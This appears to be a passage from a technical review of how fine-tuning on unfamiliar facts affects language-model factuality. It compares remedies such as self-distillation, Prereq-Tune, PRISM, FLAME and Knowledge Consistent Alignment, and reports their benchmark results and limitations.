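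$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \rho_{jh}^2 ,$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function. The margin $m_h$ is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival, which was 2 for Milan. The overlap between new fact $j$ and stored fact $h$ is $\rho_{jh}$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vectors. Forgetting becomes more likely with a higher learning rate, more new facts or closer ones, and less likely with a larger margin. The margin could explain why MaybeKnown facts suffered more.

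The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly when each has 10,000 facts. It fails when the number of facts varies, if the similarities in the table are used as the overlaps. A million identifiers would then give $S_h$ a value of about 200,000 or more, while 10,000 city-like names would give it at most 10,000. The formula therefore predicts far more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all text and causes no interference. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict rankings. Their derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, although they measured the representations moving, and that no two new facts share an answer, although countries repeat in the experiment.

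### Whether the answers matter, and whether the facts are gone

On this account, the overlap between subjects determines which facts the model forgets. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by also replacing the real countries with invented country names or random labels. For every kind of answer, the loss was between 38 and 41 points with a million city-like places, and 4 points with identifiers as places. This counts against a hypothesis in *MixSD* (2026) that forgetting comes from training on answers to which the original model gives low probability, because random labels are far less probable than real countries but did hardly any more harm.

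Another experiment did find that the answers matter. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about two sets of invented people, A and B, with different answers for each set. They then trained it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of set B. Accuracy on set A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that set, and later declined slowly. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, only the slow decline occurred.

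They attribute the collapse to a component that all keys share. If every new fact favours the same group of answers, training shifts all the stored facts in one direction and hides those with other answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, further training reverses this shift because of the normalization layer, which rescales the model's internal vectors. Subtracting the shift from the model's representations eliminated the collapse, so the facts in set A were still stored. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss after the model had learned the new facts, when much of the collapse would already have reversed, which may be why they saw so little effect from the answers.

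Some of what looks like forgetting may therefore be a failure to reach facts that the weights still hold. Dang and colleagues found that a model trained on unknown facts gave less weight to the person's name in a question and more to the surrounding words, which may be the cause. The model lost much less accuracy on the affected facts when they added a penalty to keep the output of its attention layers, which move information between words, close to its original values. The known facts they placed at the end of training repaired the damage even for types of fact those examples did not cover, so the model had not simply relearned the missing answers.

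### Keeping the unknown facts in the training data

If the damage comes from interference, a developer might prevent it without deleting anything. Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation, which trains a model while holding it close to an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained the model, now called the student, on the full mixture with the loss

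$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{teacher}}_{j,\tau}\,\big\|\,p^{\text{student}}_{j,\tau}\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the student gives the training answer a higher probability. The second compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at each position $j$ in the text $M$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the student's departs from the teacher's. The weight $\lambda$, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss penalizes that departure. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how much the comparison concentrates on the most probable tokens.

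A student can learn a new fact from this loss even though its teacher has not learned it. With $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, the loss at an answer token is lowest when the student's distribution is halfway between the teacher's and one that puts all the probability on the training answer. Suppose the training answer for Bergadena is Greece, and the teacher gives Greece 4% and Italy 30%. The loss is then lowest when the student gives Greece 52% and Italy 15%. Greece becomes the most likely answer, and the other countries keep their relative order. Ordinary training would keep pushing Greece towards 100%.

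Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on held-out facts from 15 points to about 2, and the student still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary training. Methods that limit how far the weights move, regardless of the effect on the output, did much worse. The best of them left held-out accuracy at 83.4%, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation. In a test with city-like names, matching the teacher on only its 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as matching it on the whole vocabulary, while matching it on 76 random tokens had no effect, so the likely rival answers seem to be what needs protection.

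Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied a similar spillover, in which a model applies a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. They could predict its size from the probability the model gave to key words before training. They reduced it by 50 to 95%, either by rewriting the training text or by discarding part of each weight update, while the model still learned the new information.

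Kaplan and colleagues' other remedy is to update only the attention layers and freeze the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
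| All layers, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All layers, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Attention-only training protects old facts because it prevents the model from learning new ones. Nobody has to sort the data, but the model still misses the true information that a filter would remove. The method may also be less dependable in larger models. In their appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention weights is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that only training a single part of them is enough. This conflicts with their table for the smaller model.

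Deleting the unknown facts still preserved old knowledge best. Self-distillation makes sense for a developer who also wants the model to learn the new facts and has the resources to run the teacher alongside the student.

### Ordinary instruction data

Real training data rarely consist of simple questions and answers, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with machine-written responses. They used a larger model to find facts in the data and turn them into questions. They tested each trained model on 229 held-out questions that the base model reliably answered when prompted with examples. A model judge also compared each trained model's responses to 200 instructions with reference responses, and the last column gives the share of the trained model's responses that it preferred.

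| Training | Accuracy before training | After 5 epochs | Loss from peak | Responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1% | 79.5% | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 85.2% | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 81.7% | 86.0% | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

All the losses are measured from the same peak of 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any of the three runs, which standard training reached after three epochs. Stopping there would have given a better factual score than either remedy had at the end. But Kaplan and colleagues chose the stopping point by response quality, as a developer normally would. That put it at the fourth epoch, when accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%.

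The test has only 229 questions, so the 7.4-point loss is 17 answers, and the gap between the two remedies is two answers. The result suggests that standard instruction training can cause forgetting and that the remedies help. The test is too small to show which remedy is better, and it does not measure false claims in long responses.

### Teaching the facts first

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents Prereq-Tune, which teaches a model the unfamiliar facts before it learns how to answer. It uses LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a small set of additional weights. One set first learns the facts in the training data from many paraphrased statements. A second set then learns the task, such as writing biographies, while the first stays in place, frozen. The developer then removes the first set and keeps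 the second.

During the skill training, every fact the model has to state is already in its weights, so the training does not encourage it to guess. The method works even when the people in the training data do not exist. Liu and colleagues created several versions of each fictitious person's life, each with its own knowledge add-on and matching biography. The skill add-on could produce the right biography only by using the knowledge add-on that was loaded.

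They trained Llama 3 8B this way and scored its biographies of real people with FActScore. The figures in the last two columns are approximate because they are the average accuracy multiplied by the average number of claims.

| Training | Accuracy | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, real people | 32.7% | 20.8 | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| Standard, well-known real people only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
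| Standard, fictitious people | 15.4% | 20.6 | 3.2 | 17.4 |
| Prereq-Tune, fictitious people | 45.3% | 16.0 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

Training data about the same fictitious people halved accuracy under standard training but raised it under Prereq-Tune. Shorter biographies account for part of the gain, but Prereq-Tune still did best when Liu and colleagues varied the length of the training biographies and compared models that made roughly the same number of claims. Prereq-Tune removed about five unsupported claims per biography without reducing the number of supported ones.

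A simple filter achieved about two thirds of the gain in accuracy. It kept only people whose Wikipedia pages had more than 1,000 views a month, a rough stand-in for what the model knows. But on questions about diseases and medicines, the same filter lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 65.9%, while Prereq-Tune raised it to 74.4%. For PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Liu and colleagues instead kept only the questions whose answers the base model already knew. That lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 45.3%, while Prereq-Tune raised it to 47.9%.

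### Making the model less sure of doubtful facts

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) also keeps every training example but changes the loss on doubtful statements. It gives each sentence in a response a risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for sentences whose facts have weaker support. If a sentence relies on an earlier one with a higher score, it takes that score. For tokens that state a risky fact, PRISM adds a penalty proportional to $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. The penalty grows steeply as $p$ approaches 1.

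The penalty applies only if the training token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was cut in proportion to the risk. At a risk of 0.25, the cut is a quarter. A token at 80% would fall to 60% and a rival at 10% would rise to 20%, so the penalty applies. A token at 50% would fall to 37.5% and a rival at 40% would rise to 50%, so it does not. PRISM therefore lets the model learn a doubtful fact but limits how sure it becomes. The risk score reflects whether the fact has support, not whether the base model knew it.

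Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with standard fine-tuning on three base models. PRISM's average score on three factual tests was higher by 0.5 points on Qwen3-4B, 2.8 on Qwen3-8B and 1.4 on Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest gain may be noise, since making PRISM's penalty ten times weaker left Qwen3-4B slightly below standard fine-tuning. NOVA, a method that filters out unfamiliar examples, came within a point of PRISM on both Qwen models but scored 5.8 points lower on Llama.

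In two of these tests, the model was given five retrieved passages to answer questions with, and the third checked whether its statements agreed with a given text. The scores therefore measure how well a model uses documents and provide little evidence about what it states from its own weights.

### Forgetting and inventing

The term "hallucination" ordinarily covers both forgetting and invention. A model has forgotten a fact if it used to place Milan in Italy and now places it in Greece. It is inventing one if it never learned where Lise Meitner is buried but names a village anyway. Kaplan and colleagues count only forgetting, because all their tests of hallucination use questions the base model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues' accuracy results also mostly reflect forgetting.

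Interference therefore explains why models lose facts, but not why they make up answers about unfamiliar people. Self-distillation might not reduce such answers. If the teacher confidently names the wrong village as Meitner's burial place, the loss is lower when the student stays close to that answer.

Kang and colleagues use the term "blind guess" to explain why models invent answers. A blind guess is the response a model falls back on when a question is unfamiliar. It is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples when the model ignores the content of each question. For birth years, it would be a spread of plausible years.

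How the model responds to unfamiliar questions also depends on the rewards. In a reinforcement learning test, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if declining to answer also lost 3 points, and declined more often if declining had no penalty. Its knowledge had not changed, so preserving knowledge would not have stopped the guessing.

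In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, before any fine-tuning, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. Later fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted the facts already stored. Filtering the fine-tuning data could prevent that corruption, but it cannot fully stop a model from inventing facts if the base model already tends to do so.

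Prereq-Tune's results do not show which of the two problems explains its higher accuracy. Removing the knowledge add-on removes any interference it caused, but the skill training also encourages less guessing, so either could be responsible. For people with few Wikipedia views, Prereq-Tune trained on fictitious people raised accuracy from 16.8% to 23.0%, which still leaves about ten unsupported claims per biography.

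Liu and colleagues also trained the model to answer "I don't know" to questions whose facts they had left out of the knowledge add-on. It then declined 85.6% of the questions it could not answer, compared with 85.3% for an existing method that relabels real questions the model cannot answer. Both methods also made the model decline about a third of the questions it could answer.

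## FLAME: when more accurate training answers produced a less accurate model

A simpler way to keep unfamiliar facts out of the training data is to let the base model write its own training answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposed this after a pilot experiment in which training a model on more accurate answers made it less accurate.

### The pilot: biographies with and without Wikipedia

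The pilot used Llama 2 7B and a single task, writing a biography of a named person. The researchers chose 500 people for training and 183 for testing, with a mix of nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. The base model then wrote two sets of training biographies. For the first set, the prompt contained five sample biographies, and the model wrote from its own knowledge. For the second, a search program added ten Wikipedia passages to the prompt. The samples were biographies of five of the 500 training people, and the model wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495, for a total of 4,950 per set.

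The model had the passages only while writing the second set. During training and testing, the fine-tuned models received only the request for a biography. The table gives FActScore results, with claims counted per biography.

| Model | Factuality | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with Wikipedia passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
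| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference training, retrieval-assisted preferred to own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The passages raised the base model's factuality by 16 points, yet fine-tuning on the resulting biographies produced a slightly worse model than fine-tuning on the less accurate ones. Both fine-tuned models made about the same number of supported claims, but the one trained on retrieval-assisted biographies made about two more unsupported claims per biography.

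Preference training made the difference much larger. When the preferred biography came from the model with passages and the rejected one from the model without them, factuality fell to 23.5%. In the other preference run, the base model wrote ten biographies of each person without passages, FActScore checked them against Wikipedia, and each training pair preferred a more accurate biography to a less accurate one. Training on these pairs raised factuality above the base model's. Checking against an outside source therefore helped when it was used to select among answers the model had written from its own knowledge.

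### Unfamiliar content and other explanations

Lin and colleagues think the retrieval-assisted biographies made the model less accurate because they contained facts it did not know. Schulman's account of behaviour cloning describes the same problem, but with a human expert supplying the unfamiliar facts instead of a search program.

The claim counts fit this explanation, since the model learned to make more claims without getting more of them right. But FLAME did not test which claims the base model knew. A more direct test would remove only the unknown claims from the retrieval-assisted biographies and check whether the drop in accuracy disappeared.

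Length is another possible cause, though the retrieval-assisted biographies were probably no longer than the others. On the test people, the base model made 34.5 claims per biography with passages and 36.4 without them. But the passages may have lengthened the biographies of obscure people by supplying material the model lacked. A model trained on those biographies could learn to write at full length about people it has little information about.

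The 18-point gap between the two preference runs may reflect a change of style as well as unfamiliar facts. In one run, the preferred and rejected biographies came from different prompts, so they may have differed in wording or in how many exact dates they gave. DPO can amplify such differences, and a model that gives more exact dates without knowing them makes more errors. In the other run, both biographies came from the same prompt, so accuracy was more likely to be the main consistent difference between them.

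The gap between the two fine-tuned models is 2.2 points, which could be chance. If the difference between their scores varies by about 20 points from person to person, the average difference over 183 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The drop to 23.5% is far too large to be chance, but it comes from one small model on one task.

Even when the base model was given passages, almost half of its claims lacked support, so the pilot does not show how training on fully correct biographies would affect factuality. Without passages, about six in ten claims lacked support, yet training on such biographies lowered factuality by only 1.2 points. Training a model on its own errors may do little further harm because it was already likely to make them.

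### Choosing who writes the training answer

An assistant has to handle many requests besides biographies, and a base model's own answers are poor examples of how to be helpful. FLAME therefore trains on them only for requests where facts matter. Lin and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 70B, starting with 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each instruction came with a human-written answer, and standard fine-tuning uses all of these answers.

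FLAME first sorts the instructions by whether answering them requires "factual knowledge from Wikipedia". When prompted, a model that had already had the standard fine-tuning classed 1,013 instructions as fact-based, including a request for a brief history of coffee, and 2,187 as not fact-based, including a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The sorting was rough, since the model also classed solving a cubic equation as fact-based.

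For each fact-based instruction, FLAME used a search program to find the five most similar instructions in the collection and put them, with their human answers, into the base model's prompt. These examples showed the model what a good answer looks like, but the facts had to come mainly from its own knowledge. The model wrote ten answers to each fact-based instruction, and FLAME used these for training in place of the human answer. FLAME kept the human answers for all other instructions.

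### Adding fact-checked preference pairs

The preference stage used another 20,000 instructions. In the standard version, the fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each instruction and graded them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The answers with the highest and lowest grades became the preferred and rejected answers in a pair.

FLAME adds a second kind of pair for fact-based instructions. An automatic fact-checker scores each answer claim by claim, using ten retrieved Wikipedia passages and a model with 7 billion parameters. Each pair combines the answer with the largest share of true claims, marked as preferred, with the one with the smallest share, marked as rejected. FLAME discards the pair if their helpfulness grades differ by more than half a point. The final training data had 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs.

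The fact-checker was not very reliable. When Lin and colleagues used it to rank answers by number of errors, the ranking's correlation with human judgments (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.34. Ignoring ties, the fact-checker and the humans put two answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One weakness may be that the search used the original instruction instead of the individual claim, so it could miss evidence for side details.

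Many sentences, such as "Of course.", contain no facts to check. The researchers tried to exclude them from checking by asking a model which sentences contained facts. In a test that began with standard fine-tuning, this lowered factuality on biographies from 45.0% to 42.9%, probably because the model often classified sentences wrongly.

### Results on Llama 2 70B

Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness with the 805 instructions in Alpaca Eval. A GPT-4 model compared answers from two systems, and a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In the table, each FLAME model's win rate is against the standard model trained through the same stage.

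| Training | Factuality on biographies | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five sample biographies | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 50.0% |
| FLAME fine-tuning | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 51.2% |
| Standard fine-tuning and preference training | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| FLAME fine-tuning and preference training | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

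After fine-tuning, FLAME's biographies averaged 7.3 fewer unsupported claims and 1.2 fewer supported claims than the standard model's. After preference training, they averaged 6.5 fewer unsupported claims and 1.3 more supported ones, so the final gain did not come from leaving out supported claims. With 805 instructions, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so both win rates are too close to 50% to show a difference in helpfulness.

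The standard models show how longer answers can lower factuality. Preference training made their biographies 22% longer and added a net 3.5 supported and 8.2 unsupported claims per biography. Only about 30% of the net added claims were supported, compared with 44% of the claims before preference training.

Lin and colleagues also combined the standard and FLAME versions of each stage. They tested the resulting models on biographies, on the 241 fact-based instructions in Alpaca Eval (Alpaca Fact), and on FAVA, a set of 141 instructions that call for factual knowledge.

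| Fine-tuning | Preference pairs | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Standard | Helpfulness and factuality | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| FLAME | Helpfulness | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| FLAME | Helpfulness and factuality | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

Training on the model's own answers contributed more than the fact-checked pairs on biographies, but less on the two broader sets. Before preference training, FLAME's fine-tuning brought no gain on FAVA (54.2%, compared with 54.4% for standard fine-tuning). The evidence for using self-written answers therefore comes mainly from biographies, the task that inspired the method.

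The model trained only on factuality pairs after standard fine-tuning scored 47.1% for factuality on biographies, but its win rate against the model trained only on helpfulness pairs was 40.8%. Sorting the instructions also protected helpfulness. When the researchers instead mixed human and self-written answers for every instruction during fine-tuning, the win rate fell from 51.2% to 47.6%, while factuality on biographies fell only from 49.5% to 48.4%.

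No trained version of the 70B model matched the base model's 53.1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may be an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that sometimes comes with training a model to follow instructions. Length probably contributes too, since the base model made about 29 claims per biography, compared with 39 after FLAME's fine-tuning and 54 after its preference stage. The trained models made more supported claims in total, but also more unsupported ones. FLAME reduced the harm that standard training did to factuality but did not eliminate it.

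The improvement also did not extend to every kind of test. Lin and colleagues found no significant differences between the models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

### False beliefs in the model's own answers

FLAME's fine-tuning stage does not check whether the self-written answers are true. If the base model has learned the myth that Einstein failed mathematics at school, all ten of its answers about him may repeat it. All ten still enter the training data in place of the human answer, which might have left the myth out.

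Guesses also get into the training data. If the base model does not know where Meitner is buried, its ten answers might name several different villages, and FLAME trains on all of them, even though a single answer is very weak evidence that the model knows the fact. Comparing the ten answers could have exposed many of the guesses, but FLAME does not do this.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Stick to What You Know*. In their comparison on a smaller model, FLAME's fine-tuning stage brought no gain over fine-tuning on human answers. They add that replacing the human answer discards any facts in it that the base model knows but did not include in its own answer.

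It is unclear how many false claims entered FLAME's training data. On the test biographies, 47% of the base model's claims lacked support, but the Open Assistant instructions may have been easier.

The fact-checked pairs can correct some of these errors, but probably not the ones the model makes most consistently, because each pair depends on differences among four answers to the same instruction. If one answer names the wrong village and another does not, the fact-checker can score the second higher. But when all four repeat the Einstein myth, the error lowers all their scores and has little effect on how they rank.

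Lin and colleagues' published sample answers include an error of this kind. They asked three models about Marianne McAndrew, an actress known for the 1969 film *Hello, Dolly!*. The model with standard fine-tuning dated the film to 1964, and the one that also had standard preference training dated it to 1968. The final FLAME model wrote a shorter biography than the second model, but it dated the film to 1964, as the first model had.

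### An independent replication

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained all four main versions of the 70B model and tested them on 183 biographies.

| Training | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 44.7% | 53.9% |
| FLAME fine-tuning | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Standard fine-tuning and preference training | 42.3% | 51.6% |
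| FLAME fine-tuning and preference training | 47.9% | 54.2% |

Standard preference training lowered factuality by almost the same amount in both studies, 2.4 points in the original and 2.3 in the replication. FLAME's advantage was much smaller in the replication, at 0.7 points instead of 4.8 after fine-tuning and 2.6 instead of 5.6 after both stages. The final FLAME model was also less helpful than the standard model in the replication, winning only 37.7% of the helpfulness comparisons, compared with 51.2% in the original.

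The replication was not exact. Lin and colleagues had not released their code or reward models, so Amatya and colleagues had to substitute both reward models. They also used a newer judge for the win rate and left out 1,630 examples of grading answers that the original FLAME fine-tuning included. They trained each model only once and could not tell which change mattered. Their results suggest that a gain of five points is optimistic and leave open whether fine-tuning on self-written answers helps at all.

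Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with FLAME and found no significant improvement in factuality over the untrained model. This is weak evidence against FLAME's central idea, because they reused fact-based answers that Llama 2 70B had written. The smaller model was learning from another model's knowledge, which FLAME was supposed to avoid. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had also already been through instruction training, so any harm from unfamiliar answers in that training came before FLAME began.

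## Knowledge Consistent Alignment: examining the base model before training it

FLAME changes who writes the training answers but does not check which facts the base model knows. *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Knowledge Consistent Alignment (KCA), which tests the base model before training it. KCA gives the model a short multiple-choice exam on the knowledge behind each training instruction. If the model fails, KCA removes or changes that training example.

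SliCK compares a model's answer with a single short reference answer, which works for "Where was she born?" but not for "Describe the process of photosynthesis in detail." KCA can handle both kinds of instruction because it uses multiple-choice questions, which have one correct answer even when the topic is photosynthesis.

### From an instruction to an exam

Wan and colleagues used WizardLM-Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 instructions and responses built from Alpaca. KCA processes each instruction in four steps, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, carries out the first three.

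1. GPT-3.5 decides whether the instruction calls for factual knowledge. Comparing two phones does, for example, but writing a poem in the style of the Tang dynasty does not.
2. If the instruction calls for knowledge, GPT-3.5 writes a reference passage with the background that a layperson would need.
3. GPT-3.5 turns the passage into three questions with four options each, and marks the correct options.
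4. The base model takes the exam. Its answer to each question is the option to which it gives the highest probability, and its score is the share of correct answers.

Wan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks how to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with DPO in PyTorch, a machine learning library. An exam on this might include questions on which company developed GPT-2, what PyTorch is for, and what data DPO trains on. A base model whose pretraining data predate DPO might answer the first two correctly. If it then gave "numerical ratings of single responses" a slightly higher probability than the correct option for DPO, "pairs of preferred and rejected responses", it would score two out of three and fail the exam.

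The GPT-3.5 steps cost about 1.4 cents per instruction, or at most $1,000 for the whole set. A developer can reuse the same exams for other base models.

### What a pass means

The pass mark is 0.67, and two correct answers out of three give 0.667. Taken literally, the model must therefore answer all three questions correctly, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' description of a pass as "more than two" correct answers. A model that guesses passes with probability

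$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%.$$

If two correct answers were enough, for instance because the software rounded the score up, a guessing model would pass with probability

$$3\left(\tfrac14\right)^2\tfrac34 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^3 = \tfrac{10}{64} \approx 15.6\%.$$

The strict pass mark makes sense if one missing fact can spoil a training example. A model that can answer the questions on GPT-2 and PyTorch but guesses on DPO fails three times out of four, whereas it would always pass if two correct answers were enough. But the strict rule also rejects good examples. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly passes 51% of the time, compared with 90% under the looser rule.

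Even three correct answers are weak evidence that the model could have written the training response. Picking Vienna from a list of four cities is easier than naming it unprompted. Gekhman and colleagues found that testing recognition was worse at identifying unknown facts than sampling the model's own answers. The exam also covers only a small part of the material. A biography of Lise Meitner may contain thirty claims. A model could pass by correctly answering questions about Vienna, fission and Otto Hahn without knowing that she is buried in Bramley, and the Bramley claim would stay in the training data.

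KCA doesn't check the reference passages or answer keys against an outside source. GPT-3.5 also has the training response in its prompt, labeled "Gold Answer", when it writes the passage, so a false statement in the response can end up in the exam. Suppose a response contains the false claim that Meitner won the Nobel Prize in 1944, and the exam includes a question about the year. A base model that hasn't learned this claim will probably fail, and KCA will treat the response as unfamiliar. But if a response repeats the myth that Einstein failed mathematics and the base model has learned it too, the model passes and the myth stays in the training data. KCA therefore measures agreement between GPT-3.5 and the base model, which is a form of internal verification even though another model writes the questions.

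### Three treatments for failed exams

Wan and colleagues compared three ways of treating an instruction whose exam the base model fails:

- Discard the instruction and its response.
- Add the reference passage to the instruction, so that the model can read the unfamiliar facts instead of having to recall them. Wan and colleagues call this open-book tuning.
- Keep the instruction but replace the response with "I don't know the factual information required to answer this instruction".

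The researchers fine-tuned four base models for three epochs with each treatment and without any. They tested the models on four sets of 80 to 300 prompts: LIMAEval, VicunaEval, WizardLMEval and a sample of TruthfulQA. GPT-4 judged whether each response conflicted with a reference passage or other factual information. The hallucination rate is the share of responses with at least one conflict. GPT-4 also rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. The table shows the average hallucination rate across the four sets, with average helpfulness in brackets.

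| Base model | Standard | Discard | Add passage | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 65.7% (5.6) | 62.0% (5.7) | 68.1% (5.6) | 54.4% (2.9) |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.4% (7.8) | 38.1% (7.8) | 39.4% (7.8) | 37.0% (6.6) |
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% (7.7) | 39.0% (7.7) | 38.9% (7.8) | 36.4% (7.3) |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.4% (8.2) | 33.7% (8.3) | 32.8% (8.4) | 30.1% (6.9) |

Discarding lowered the hallucination rate for every base model on every set and left helpfulness almost unchanged, but most of the reductions were small. On LIMAEval, the largest set, they ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 points, or about three to seven responses. For Mistral on VicunaEval, the reduction was a single response. Llama 2 7B had the largest reduction on TruthfulQA, at 9.6 points, but Llama 2 13B improved by only 0.5 points. Sixteen improvements out of sixteen are unlikely to be pure chance, though the tests are not independent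 because all the models answered the same prompts.

Even if the improvement is real, the exam may not be the cause. Discarding examples shortens training and shifts the mix of data away from factual questions towards tasks such as writing and editing. For Pythia, the failed instructions made up about 30% of the data. A good control would discard the same number of knowledge-demanding instructions at random. Wan and colleagues' tables include no random-discard control.

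Response length is another possible explanation, since a single conflict makes a response count as a hallucination. If each claim has a 3% chance of conflicting with the passage, a response with 20 claims has a 46% chance of containing a conflict, while one with 10 claims has a 26% chance. Wan and colleagues' tables do not give response lengths, so the treated models may simply have written less.

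Adding the passage worked about as well as discarding examples for three of the base models, and it kept every training response. The model can probably fit the unfamiliar parts of a response by copying from the passage, so training does less to push it to store or invent facts. But Pythia's hallucination rate on LIMAEval rose from 58.0% to 65.5%. Wan and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on so many instructions with passages that it did poorly on test prompts without them.

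They also tested the models on MS MARCO and ACI-Bench, where the prompt supplies the text to summarize, and measured how closely the wording of the summaries matched reference answers. The results were mixed. Pythia improved under every treatment on both sets, while Mistral scored lower under every treatment on ACI-Bench. These tests show little about what a model states from its own weights.

As further evidence, Wan and colleagues point out that base models with larger knowledge gaps hallucinated more after standard training. But this would happen even if unfamiliar training data did no harm, because a model that knows less can answer fewer questions correctly.

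### Counting the refusals

The hallucination rates for refusal training, which appears to work best in the table, leave out every prompt the model refused. With this training, Pythia refused 94.68% of the TruthfulQA questions, which is consistent with 89 refusals out of 94. Its hallucination rate on this set was 60%, compared with 85% under standard training, but the 60% is based on about five answers.

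The table shows what happened to all the prompts in three cases, calculated from the published hallucination and refusal rates.

| Base model and test | Training | Hallucinated | Answered without hallucinating | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | Standard | 63.8% | 36.2% | – |
| | Refusal | 31.4% | 32.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, WizardLMEval | Standard | 38.1% | 61.9% | – |
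| | Refusal | 26.2% | 43.6% | 30.2% |
| Pythia 7B, TruthfulQA | Standard | 85.1% | 14.9% | – |
| | Refusal | 3.2% | 2.1% | 94.7% |

Refusal training halved Llama 2 7B's hallucinations on TruthfulQA with the loss of few good answers, which is a better result than it appears from the published rates. But on WizardLMEval, Llama 2 13B lost more good answers than hallucinations. If it had refused 30% of the prompts at random, its hallucination rate on the rest would have stayed at 38.1%. The actual rate was 37.6%, so the training did almost no better than random refusals.

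Wan and colleagues have evidence that refusals generally fell on the harder prompts. Standard models hallucinated considerably more on the prompts that their refusal-trained counterparts declined than on the other prompts. But models that knew more did not always refuse less. Llama 2 13B failed fewer exams than Llama 2 7B, yet after refusal training it refused more often on three of the four test sets.

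The task in one of the paper's sample prompts was to use Cantor's diagonal argument to prove that some infinite sets are too large to list. The standard Llama 2 7B wrongly concluded that the natural numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) cannot be listed, and the model trained with discarding wrongly concluded that the fractions cannot be listed. The refusal-trained model answered that it did not know. Discarding had removed unfamiliar examples from the training data but had not added any examples of declining to answer.

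### R-Tuning and the cost of replacing answers

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had already used a model's own failures to decide where to teach uncertainty. In *R-Tuning*, they asked a base model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. Their main method kept the correct answer in the training data and added a statement that the model was sure if its own answer had been right and unsure if it had been wrong. This method still trains the model to learn unfamiliar facts, so it does not prevent the interference that Kaplan and colleagues described.

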